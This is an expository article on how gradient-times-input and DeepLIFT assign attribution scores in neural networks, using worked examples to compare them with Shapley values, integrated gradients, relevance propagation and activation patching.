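# Gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT: how they assign relevance, and where saturation and sign errors separate them from measured effects

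## What does an attribution score claim, and what can it be checked against?

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the features of its input or the model's internal parts. If an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution method gives each pixel a signed number, called an attribution score, which is positive if the pixel raised the classifier's score for "fireboat" and negative if it lowered it. Researchers use these scores to debug models, to find the stretches of DNA that drive a genomics model's prediction, and to locate the components behind a particular behaviour in a language model. Gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT are among the attribution methods that need the least computation. Both can give a small or wrongly signed score to a feature or component that matters, and researchers can detect this only by changing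 that feature or component and running the model again.

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing the network's output from its input is called a forward pass. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the output, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if only that feature changed slightly. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input.

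Classifiers and language models produce one raw score, a logit, for each class or each candidate next word. The softmax function turns logits z1, z2, … into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: pi = exp(zi) / Σj exp(zj). Attribution usually targets a logit or a difference between logits, because a class's probability can rise when other logits fall, even if its own logit stays the same. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax in their attention heads to compute attention weights. These are positive numbers that sum to one and determine how much the head draws from each position in the text.

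One unit and two features are enough to show most of the difficulties:

y = 3·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1)

At the input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 2, so y = 6. An attribution method has to split that 6 between x1 and x2.

### Credit relative to a reference

Crediting a feature with an effect means comparing the output with what it would have been without that feature. Every input to a network must have a value, so a feature can't be removed without putting another value in its place. The reference, or baseline, supplies that value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution only relative to a baseline input, and suggest choosing one for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image in object recognition. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation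 Differences*, used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. The example network's reference is (0, 0), where the sum inside the ReLU is −1 and y = 0.

Attribution scores depend on the choice of reference, even when the model and input stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets ½. With (1, 0), the second feature gets everything because only it differs from its reference. The example network also outputs 0 at (1, 0), so using that point as the reference leaves a difference of 6 to explain and assigns all of it to x2.

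To give a feature an attribution score is therefore to claim that the feature accounts for that much of the difference between the output and a reference output. Many methods require the scores to add up to the whole difference, a property that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta and Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This property is easy to check, but very different scores can satisfy it. If the difference is 6, for example, two features could be scored (6, 0), (0, 6) or (100, −94). To choose between these, we need to know how the output changes when the features change. Sarpong and Commey warn that treating attributions as if they were such causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation, so we have to measure how well the two agree.

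### Removing features, singly and together

The interventional effect of a feature is the change in output when someone sets the feature to another value and re-runs the network. The example network has only four cases to run.

| Input (x1, x2) | Sum inside the ReLU | Output y | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | none |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | x1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | x2 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | both |

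Removing x1 alone lowers the output by 3. Removing x2 alone lowers it by 6, and so does removing both. The single effects sum to 9, so no set of scores can equal them and also add up to the total of 6. The discrepancy comes from the ReLU. Removing x2 already brings the output to its floor, so removing x1 as well can't lower it further. Adding x1 alone to the reference doesn't change the output, and adding x2 alone raises it by 3. These effects sum to 3, which is as far below 6 as 9 is above it. A score for x1 that differs from 3 may therefore be a reasonable measure of something other than the effect of removing x1 alone.

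In other networks, single removals err in the opposite direction and understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider an OR gate, a component that is active if either of two others is active. When both inputs are active, removing one doesn't change the output, so only removing both shows that they matter. Language models have similar "backup" attention heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a single removal showed only the remaining 0.3. In such cases, testing attribution scores only against single removals would penalize a method for crediting components that do matter.

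Removal is also a flawed check because an image with a few hundred pixels blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall simply because the input is unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. As the next two definitions show, axioms do not settle whether a score is correct either, but they clarify what each kind of score averages.

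### Two ways of averaging: Shapley values and integrated gradients

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start from the reference, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. With n features, and with f(S) for the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values,

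φi = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are two orders for the example network. If x1 comes first, it adds 0, and x2 then adds 6. If x2 comes first, it adds 3, and x1 then adds 3. The averages are 1.5 for x1 and 4.5 for x2, which sum to 6.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output; a missing feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but the conditions don't specify what "missing" should mean. Lundberg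 and Lee replace missing features with an expectation over the data, given the features that are present, while the calculation above uses one fixed reference. The two methods can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, average along a path instead of over orders. All features move together in a straight line from the reference r to the input x, and the method averages the gradient along the way:

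IGi = (xi − ri) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi ( r + α·(x − r) ) dα.

In the example network, the path consists of the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 1. That sum is negative for the first third of the path, so both derivatives are zero there. Over the remaining two thirds, the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 3 and 6. Integrated gradients therefore gives x1 a score of 3 × ⅔ = 2 and x2 a score of 6 × ⅔ = 4, which also sum to 6.

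The same 6 therefore has two principled splits, (1.5, 4.5) and (2, 4), and neither matches the single removals, (3, 6). The two principles can disagree much more than this. For the minimum of x1 and x2 at (1, 3), with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the entire output to x1, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Shapley values are one defensible average of many interventions, so a low correlation with them does not by itself show that a score is wrong.

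### Activation patching

Activation patching is the counterpart, inside a network, of removing a feature. It replaces an internal activation with its value on a different input, then runs the rest of the forward pass. In the example network, the ReLU has activation 2 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 1). Replacing the 2 with the 1 during the run on (1, 1) lowers y from 6 to 3, as removing x1 did, because x1 affects the output only through the ReLU. In a large network, a feature has many routes to the output, and patching can test the components along them one by one.

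*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run it processes the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation restored to its clean value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method does not detect components that serve both prompts equally, for instance by registering that the sentence is about a location. The result therefore depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, just as a DeepLIFT score depends on the choice of reference.

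Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n this way:

I(n) = L( M(clean), with n set to its value on the corrupted prompt ) − L( M(clean) ),

where M is the model and L is a number computed from its logits. A component that supports the behaviour has a negative effect under this convention when L measures how strongly the behaviour occurs. The same definition covers a set of components, overwritten together.

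The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a clean activation tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether the component is necessary. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one destroys it. The example network came close to this case, since adding x1 alone to the reference left the output unchanged, but removing x1 lowered the output by 3.

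The replacement value can come from a second prompt, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists zero, the average over many inputs and the value from a run with noise in the input. The choice can change the result considerably. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in GPT-2 XL that recall facts, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in another subject. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never normally reaches, and they recommend the swap. They also recommend measuring a difference between logits (here "Paris" minus "Rome") rather than a probability, because a probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. A patching result is a measurement, unlike an attribution score, but it measures only the effect of one replacement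 on one metric. A fair test therefore has to give the attribution method the same pair of prompts and the same metric.

### Why anyone uses a cheaper score

Even if interventions are the standard, running all of them takes too much computation, because each single removal or patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes. Joint interventions require even more computation. Exact Shapley values need the output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, which is manageable for one image but takes a lot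 of computation over a large dataset.

The attribution methods that need little compute were developed in image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of a class's logit, which takes one backward pass; they noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique in 2010. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributed the output backwards through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer, to give each pixel a signed score. DeepLIFT first appeared in a preprint by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), *Not Just A Black Box*, which introduced the reference and summation-to-delta and showed that the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient-times-input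 in ReLU networks. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje added a separate treatment of positive and negative contributions, and integrated gradients date from the same year. Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues credit to a 2022 proposal by Nanda, applies the gradient estimate to internal activations. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every component in the model for one pair of prompts.

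## How does gradient-times-input assign relevance?

Gradient-times-input estimates the effect of removing a feature from the slope of the output at the actual input. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of x1, and x1 is now 1, then taking x1 down to 0 should lower the output by about 3. For a network f and an input x,

f(x with xi set to 0) ≈ f(x) − xi · ∂f/∂xi.

Each feature's attribution score is the product xi · ∂f/∂xi. Shrikumar and colleagues interpreted this product as a first-order Taylor approximation, an estimate that follows a curve's tangent instead of the curve, in their 2016 preprint. They had already found that it made image maps much clearer than the gradient alone. But clearer maps are weak evidence, because some of the sharpness may come from the image that multiplies the gradient, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based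 Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

They give a better reason for the multiplication, using the linear model C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, which predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show where an extra dollar would earn most. If the person has put 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 20 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 200, the amounts each investment contributes to the predicted capital.

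Zero is the reference in this calculation, although the user never has to choose it. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, part of the documentation of an open-source attribution library, lists the method as needing no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues noted in 2017 that it implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. What zero stands for depends on how someone prepared the data. It is a black pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel of average brightness if the preparation subtracted the mean, so a change of encoding can alter a score and even its sign. With an explicit reference r, the score becomes

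(xi − ri) · ∂f/∂xi,

with the derivative still taken at x.

The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant as the feature changes. Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing xi alone as xi times the average of ∂f/∂xi as that feature goes from zero to its actual value. Gradient-times-input replaces this average with the derivative at the actual value. It also leaves out interactions, which are effects that depend on several features changing together. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes this explicit with a Taylor expansion, in which interactions appear only in the higher-order terms.

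### The backward pass, layer by layer

The backward pass runs from the output to the input, multiplying by one local slope at each step. Suppose a unit computes z = Σ wi·xi + b, and the derivative of the output with respect to z is g. The derivative with respect to xi is then wi·g, and with respect to the bias b it is g. If a feature feeds several units, its derivative is the sum of their terms. At a ReLU, the pass multiplies by 1 if z is positive and by 0 if z is negative, so no gradient flows back through an inactive unit. Because this factor switches abruptly, scores jump when z crosses zero.

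In the running example, y = 3a, where a = ReLU(z) and z = x1 + 2·x2 − 1. At the input (1, 1) the pass gives these numbers:

| Quantity | Value | Derivative of y | Value × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output a | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ReLU input z | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Feature x1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature x2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Bias | −1 | 3 | −3 |

The scores of 3 and 6 equal the effects of removing each feature alone, because neither removal takes z below zero and the ReLU's slope stays at 1. Removing both features makes z negative, where the ReLU is flat, so the output falls by only 6 although the scores sum to 9. Near (1, 1), the network is identical to the function 3·x1 + 6·x2 − 3. At the reference, this function gives −3 but the network gives 0, which accounts for the overshoot of 3. With (1, 0) as the reference, there is no overshoot because z never becomes negative between the reference and the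 input.

In a deeper network, a feature affects the output along many paths. Ancona and colleagues write the output's derivative with respect to the feature as a sum over these paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes at its nonlinear units. In a ReLU network each slope is 0 or 1, so it either closes a path or leaves it open. With the set of open paths fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, regardless of depth. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a numerical check in which the input scores and the bias terms together reproduced a ReLU network's output to within 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of rounding error. The check works only with dropout off, because dropout disables units at random during training and the forward and backward passes may then use different sets of open paths.

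### What the scores add up to

The scores for the running example miss the total because of the bias. A theorem of Euler's gives the sum for a much wider class of functions. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number α multiplies its output by αᵏ:

f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α, and then setting α to 1, gives

Σi xi · ∂f/∂xi = k · f(x).

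The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. If f(0) = 0, a complete attribution should sum to f(x), so the scores have the right total when k = 1. They sum to 2f(x) when k = 2 and to zero when k = 0.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that, for a homogeneous function of degree k ≥ 1, each feature's integrated-gradients score from a zero reference equals its gradient-times-input score divided by k. This holds because the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ for α between 0 and 1 is 1/k. When k = 1, a single backward pass therefore gives exactly the scores that integrated gradients otherwise need many passes to approximate.

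ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous of degree 1. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum, and each ReLU then doubles its output because its only kink is at zero. Fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections and max pooling preserve this property. Without its bias, the running example is 3·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2). At (1, 1) it gives 9, the sum of the scores 3 and 6. Hesse and colleagues propose building networks this way and report that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

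Most networks do have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat each bias as one more input. The ReLU network then has degree 1 in its features and biases together, and

f(x) = Σi xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σj bj · ∂f/∂bj.

For the running example this is 3 + 6 − 3 = 6. Srinivas and Fleuret count the constants in batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using averages recorded in training, as bias terms too, and found that these constants were often much larger than the explicit biases. A curved nonlinearity adds another constant, equal to its output minus the product of its slope and its input. The input scores of a practical image classifier may therefore sum to a value far from its output.

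Two methods can give attributions that sum to the output and still rank the features differently. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, equals 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1, and is 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6. Integrated gradients from zero give (2.5, 3.5), which ranks x2 higher, while gradient-times-input gives (4.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call the first ranking counter-intuitive because the output at that point is three times as sensitive to x1. But setting either feature to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so the two features are equally important when measured by removing one at a time. The example therefore supports gradient-times-input only as a description of how the output responds to small changes in the features.

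#### Products

Transformers contain operations whose degree is not 1. For example, an attention head compares two positions in a text by multiplying a query by a key, both of which the model computes by applying learned weights to its internal representations. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this to single numbers. Suppose the representation X is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5. The query is then 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product from 180 to 0. The derivative of the product with respect to X is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120, so gradient-times-input estimates a change of 3·120 = 360.

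The product is 20·X², which has degree 2, so Euler's theorem predicts the doubling. The chain rule adds the effect of X through the query, with the key held fixed, to its effect through the key, with the query held fixed. Each effect is 180, which is correct for removing that factor alone, since a product is zero when either factor is zero. The single effects in the running example also summed to more than the total, but they belonged to two separately removable features. Here both effects belong to X, and setting X to zero lowers the product by only 180, not 360.

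A reference closer to the actual value reduces the error. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100, while the estimate is 120. Edin and colleagues correct the overcount by halving the gradient at such products. Transformers also have such products where attention weights multiply the information they select and where one part of a layer gates another.

#### Normalization

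Transformers also rescale their activations repeatedly to keep them in a stable range. A small version of this operation is

f(x1, x2) = x1 / √(x1² + x2²).

At (3, 4) the output is 3/5 = 0.6. The derivatives are 16/125 = 0.128 for x1 and −12/125 = −0.096 for x2, and multiplying by the inputs gives scores of +0.384 and −0.384, which cancel exactly. Doubling both features leaves the output at 0.6, so the function has degree 0, and its scores sum to zero at every input where it is defined. The equal balance of positive and negative scores is therefore a property of the layer and does not show that the evidence in the input is evenly divided.

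Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the corresponding result for LayerNorm, the normalization layer in the transformers they studied. Its core subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by √(ε + Var), where Var is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They found that

sum of scores before the layer = [1 − Var/(ε + Var)] · sum of scores after it.

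With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains after the backward pass through this layer. This fraction goes to zero as ε does, in agreement with Euler's theorem. Subtracting the mean is an operation of degree 1, and Ali and colleagues confirm that this step preserves the total, so the loss comes entirely from the division.

They found that attention heads also fail to preserve total relevance. If a head's attention weights were constants, its weighted average of the token vectors would be linear and would preserve the total. But the weights depend on the same tokens. Assuming, for simplicity, that the vectors and the matching scores average to zero, the totals before and after the head differ by a term proportional to the covariance between the vectors and the scores. Depending on the sign of that term, the map can assign a head too much or too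 little relevance.

Ali and colleagues tested whether these losses matter in trained models by comparing the output with the sum of the input scores for two transformers, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews and one that recognized handwritten digits. The gradient-times-input sums followed the output poorly, and for the digit model they were almost anticorrelated with it. The sums followed the output much more closely when the researchers modified the backward pass to hold the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor constant.

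The total is therefore unreliable in transformers, but the individual scores may still be useful. In the two-feature example, removing x1 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, and removing x2 raises it from 0.6 to 1. Both scores have the right sign, but x1's score of 0.384 is well below the 0.6 drop caused by removing it.

### The same scores from relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from conservation instead of slopes. The basic rule gives the output unit a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rj among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

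Ri = Σj [ xi·wij / (Σi′ xi′·wi′j + bj) ] · Rj,

where wij is the weight from i to j. In the running example, the ReLU unit has a relevance of 6. Its weighted sum of 2 consists of 1 from x1, 2 from x2 and −1 from the bias. Their shares are ½, 1 and −½, so they get 3, 6 and −3, the same numbers as in the table above.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the agreement by following relevance through two successive layers. The relevance arriving at a unit is proportional to the unit's activation, and the rule divides it by the unit's weighted sum when it leaves. An active ReLU's activation equals its weighted sum, so the two cancel. An inactive ReLU has an activation of zero and gets no relevance, just as it blocks the gradient. Only the feature's value and the weights along paths through active ReLUs remain, and their product is gradient-times-input.

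The proof requires that the bias be part of the denominator and that any small constant added there for numerical stability shrink to zero. The starting relevance must equal the output before any final sigmoid or softmax; a different starting value multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Ancona and colleagues showed that the basic rule amounts to a backward pass that replaces the slope f′(z), used by the gradient, with the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, so the proof also requires nonlinear units for which the two agree. They agree for a ReLU, but for a tanh unit at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 near z = 0, so at z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues also found that, with sigmoid units, the basic rule concentrated relevance on a few features and produced no meaningful maps.

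When the conditions hold, the two kinds of map are the same calculation, so a match between them does not independently confirm either. The proof does not cover other relevance-propagation rules, which distribute credit differently.

### From input features to internal components

The Taylor estimate applies equally to an activation inside the network. Multiplying an activation n by the derivative of the output with respect to n gives gradient-times-activation, which estimates the effect of setting n to zero. For the ReLU in the running example, the score is 2·3 = 6, which equals the whole output.

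Attribution patching replaces the zero with the activation's value on a second prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he began at the AI company Anthropic, presents it as a linear approximation to activation patching. Kramár and colleagues also credit Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) with suggesting the same expansion. In the notation of the exact effect I(n), the estimate is

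Î(n) = [ n(corrupted) − n(clean) ] · ∂L/∂n,

where the derivative comes from the run on the clean prompt. The output of an attention head is a list of numbers. In that case the formula multiplies each number's difference by its own derivative and adds the results. The sign convention is that of I(n), the opposite of the form with (xi − ri). To estimate the reverse intervention, which restores a clean activation in the corrupted run, the derivative has to come from the corrupted run.

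The estimate treats everything between the patched activation and the metric as linear, so its accuracy depends on where the patch goes. In the running example, with (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, patching the ReLU's output changes it from 2 to 0, and the estimate of (0 − 2)·3 = −6 is exact. Patching the ReLU's input changes it from 2 to −1. The true effect is still −6, but the estimate is (−1 − 2)·3 = −9, because it now treats the ReLU as linear too.

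Researchers usually want a component's importance over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive effects on some pairs and negative effects on others don't cancel out. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the estimate to the connections between components. For a connection from one component to another, it multiplies the difference in the first component's output by the derivative of the metric with respect to the second component's input. This estimates how the metric would change if only the second component received the changed output.

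For one prompt pair, two forward passes record every activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, and one backward pass from the clean run gives the derivative at every activation. Computing the scores then takes only multiplication. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the number of passes grows with the number of examples alone, whereas in activation patching it grows with examples times components. With 100 prompt pairs and 10,000 components, activation patching needs a million patched forward passes, while attribution patching needs 200 forward and 100 backward passes. Going from attention heads to single neurons adds no passes to attribution patching, and trying another corrupted prompt adds only one forward pass, since the clean activations and derivatives stay the same.

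## How does DeepLIFT assign relevance?

Gradient-times-input overshot the total in the running example because it applies the slope at the actual input to the whole distance back to the reference. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) runs the network on both the actual input and the reference, then compares the two runs unit by unit. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

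### From two forward passes to a score

The calculation starts by running the reference input through the network and recording every activation. A second run on the actual input gives each unit a difference from its reference value, written Δ. The method then works back from the output, layer by layer, and finds a multiplier for each connection. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier from a unit x to a later unit t as

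m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx,

where the contribution C(x→t) is the part of Δt credited to Δx. A derivative is the same ratio for an infinitesimally small change. If x affects t through the units y1, y2, …, the multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives:

m(x→t) = Σj m(x→yj) · m(yj→t).

DeepLIFT uses the chain rule for multipliers to work backward from the output to the input. It then multiplies each input feature's multiplier by that feature's difference from reference to get its attribution score. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are.

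In the running example, the ReLU's input z moves from −1 to 2 and its output a moves from 0 to 2, so the multiplier from z to a is 2/3.

| Quantity | Reference run | Actual run | Difference | Multiplier to y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output a | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ReLU input z | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 · 2/3 = 2 | 6 |
| Feature x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Feature x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 · 2 = 4 | 4 |

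The contributions add up to 6 at every stage, which is the summation-to-delta property: Σi C(xi→t) = Δt for any set of units that is just sufficient to compute t. The chain rule preserves the total as long as each unit's difference is fully divided among its inputs:

Σi Δxi · m(xi→t) = Σj [ Σi C(xi→yj) ] · m(yj→t) = Σj Δyj · m(yj→t) = Δt.

The bias gets no score because it is the same in both runs and cancels in every difference. In layer-wise relevance propagation, biases can absorb part of the total. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give this as the reason DeepLIFT's decomposition is exact and layer-wise relevance propagation's is not.

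DeepLIFT's scores of 2 and 4 are each a third below the effects of removing each feature alone, which are 3 and 6. As z rises from −1 to 2, the ReLU's output stays at zero for the first third of the distance. The ratio of 2/3 averages over this flat section, but removing either feature alone doesn't bring z below zero. Removing both does, and DeepLIFT gets that total effect right. It also correctly estimates the size of the effect of a patch at the ReLU's input, which attribution patching overestimated.

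The two methods differ here because of the bias. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference gives every unit a reference activation of zero. The ratio for each ReLU then equals its slope, so DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input give identical scores. This also follows from the equivalences that Ancona and colleagues proved between each method and layer-wise relevance propagation.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

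The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If y = b + Σ wi·xi, then Δy = Σ wi·Δxi, and the multiplier from xi to y is the weight wi.

The Rescale rule applies to nonlinear functions with one input, such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. The single input must receive all of Δy, so its multiplier is Δy/Δx. This ratio can be well above zero where the derivative is zero, so DeepLIFT can assign relevance to the inputs of a saturated unit.

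The ratio also removes the jumps in gradient-times-input scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider one ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is 10 + ε, for a small positive ε, the output is ε. Gradient-times-input gives the input a score of 10 + ε and the bias a score of −10, although both scores were 0 when the input was just below 10. With a zero reference, the Rescale multiplier is ε/(10 + ε), so the input's score is ε, which grows smoothly from zero.

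When Δx is close to zero, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so the rule uses the derivative at the reference instead. This substitution affects the scores even though the unit contributes nothing. Suppose z = x1 − x2 feeds a sigmoid, the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Then Δz is 0, and the sigmoid's slope of 0.25 gives scores of 0.25 and −0.25. If a programmer entered a slope of 0.5 by mistake, the scores would be 0.5 and −0.5, which also sum to zero. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) planted an error of this kind in their own code as a test. Checking that the scores summed to the change in output did not reveal it, but moving the reference very close to the input did, because the multipliers should then match the ordinary gradient.

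### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale uses one multiplier for everything that enters a unit. RevealCancel separates the positive and negative parts of the unit's input difference, Δx⁺ and Δx⁻, and gives each its own multiplier. For a unit y = f(x) with reference input x⁰, the two parts of the output difference are

Δy⁺ = ½·[ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰) ] + ½·[ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) ],

Δy⁻ = ½·[ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰) ] + ½·[ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) ],

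and the multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. Each formula averages the effect of adding one part before the other and after it. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part.

The Linear rule adds each positive term wi·Δxi to the next unit's positive part and each negative term to its negative part. If a unit's own parts cancel, for example +2 and −2, its difference is zero. The rule then uses half the weight as the multiplier to each part of the next unit, so that relevance can still pass back through the unit.

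At (1, 1), both features of the running example increase z, so there is no negative part. RevealCancel then reduces to Rescale and gives scores of 2 and 4, the same as integrated gradients.

Rescale and RevealCancel give different scores at the input (5, −1), where x1 adds 5 to z and x2 subtracts 2. Again z goes from −1 to 2 and y from 0 to 6. Rescale multiplies the two terms by 2/3 and then by 3, for scores of 10 and −4. RevealCancel averages each term's effect on the ReLU over the two orders in which the terms can be added. The positive term raises the ReLU from 0 to 4 when added first and from 0 to 2 when added second, an average increase of 3. The negative term has no effect when added first and lowers the ReLU from 4 to 2 when added second, an average change of −1. Multiplying these averages by the output weight of 3 gives scores of 9 and −3, which are the exact Shapley values.

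They are exact because each part contains only one feature. At (1, 1), both features are in the positive part, which receives the full 6. Dividing it in proportion to the features' terms gives (2, 4) instead of the Shapley values (1.5, 4.5). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes both rules as instances of one approximation, which sorts a unit's inputs into K groups, computes each group's Shapley value exactly, and divides it proportionally within the group. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups would give a closer approximation, but the computation grows exponentially with K.

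Rescale is sometimes preferable to RevealCancel. At (1.5, −0.5), z is −0.5, so the output is 0, as at the reference. Rescale scores both features 0, while RevealCancel gives them 0.75 and −0.75, because x1 would have activated the ReLU if x2 had stayed at 0. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a weak input to a unit that never fires may be noise, in which case scores of zero are better. For their DNA model, they used Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer that combines them.

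### Choosing the reference

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users choosing a reference to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they used all zeros, which matches the black background. Besides producing a neutral output, the reference should contain no signal of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues note that someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions relative to that photograph would partly reflect the alteration.

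An all-zero reference can be a poor choice, for example with DNA. A model usually receives four numbers for each position, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so all zeros means no letter is present. Suppose the model is a single linear unit, and we add 5 to all four weights at one position and subtract 5 from the bias. The output stays the same for every real sequence, but the score at that position, measured against a zero reference, rises by 5. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues removed this ambiguity by subtracting the mean weight at each position and adjusting the bias to compensate.

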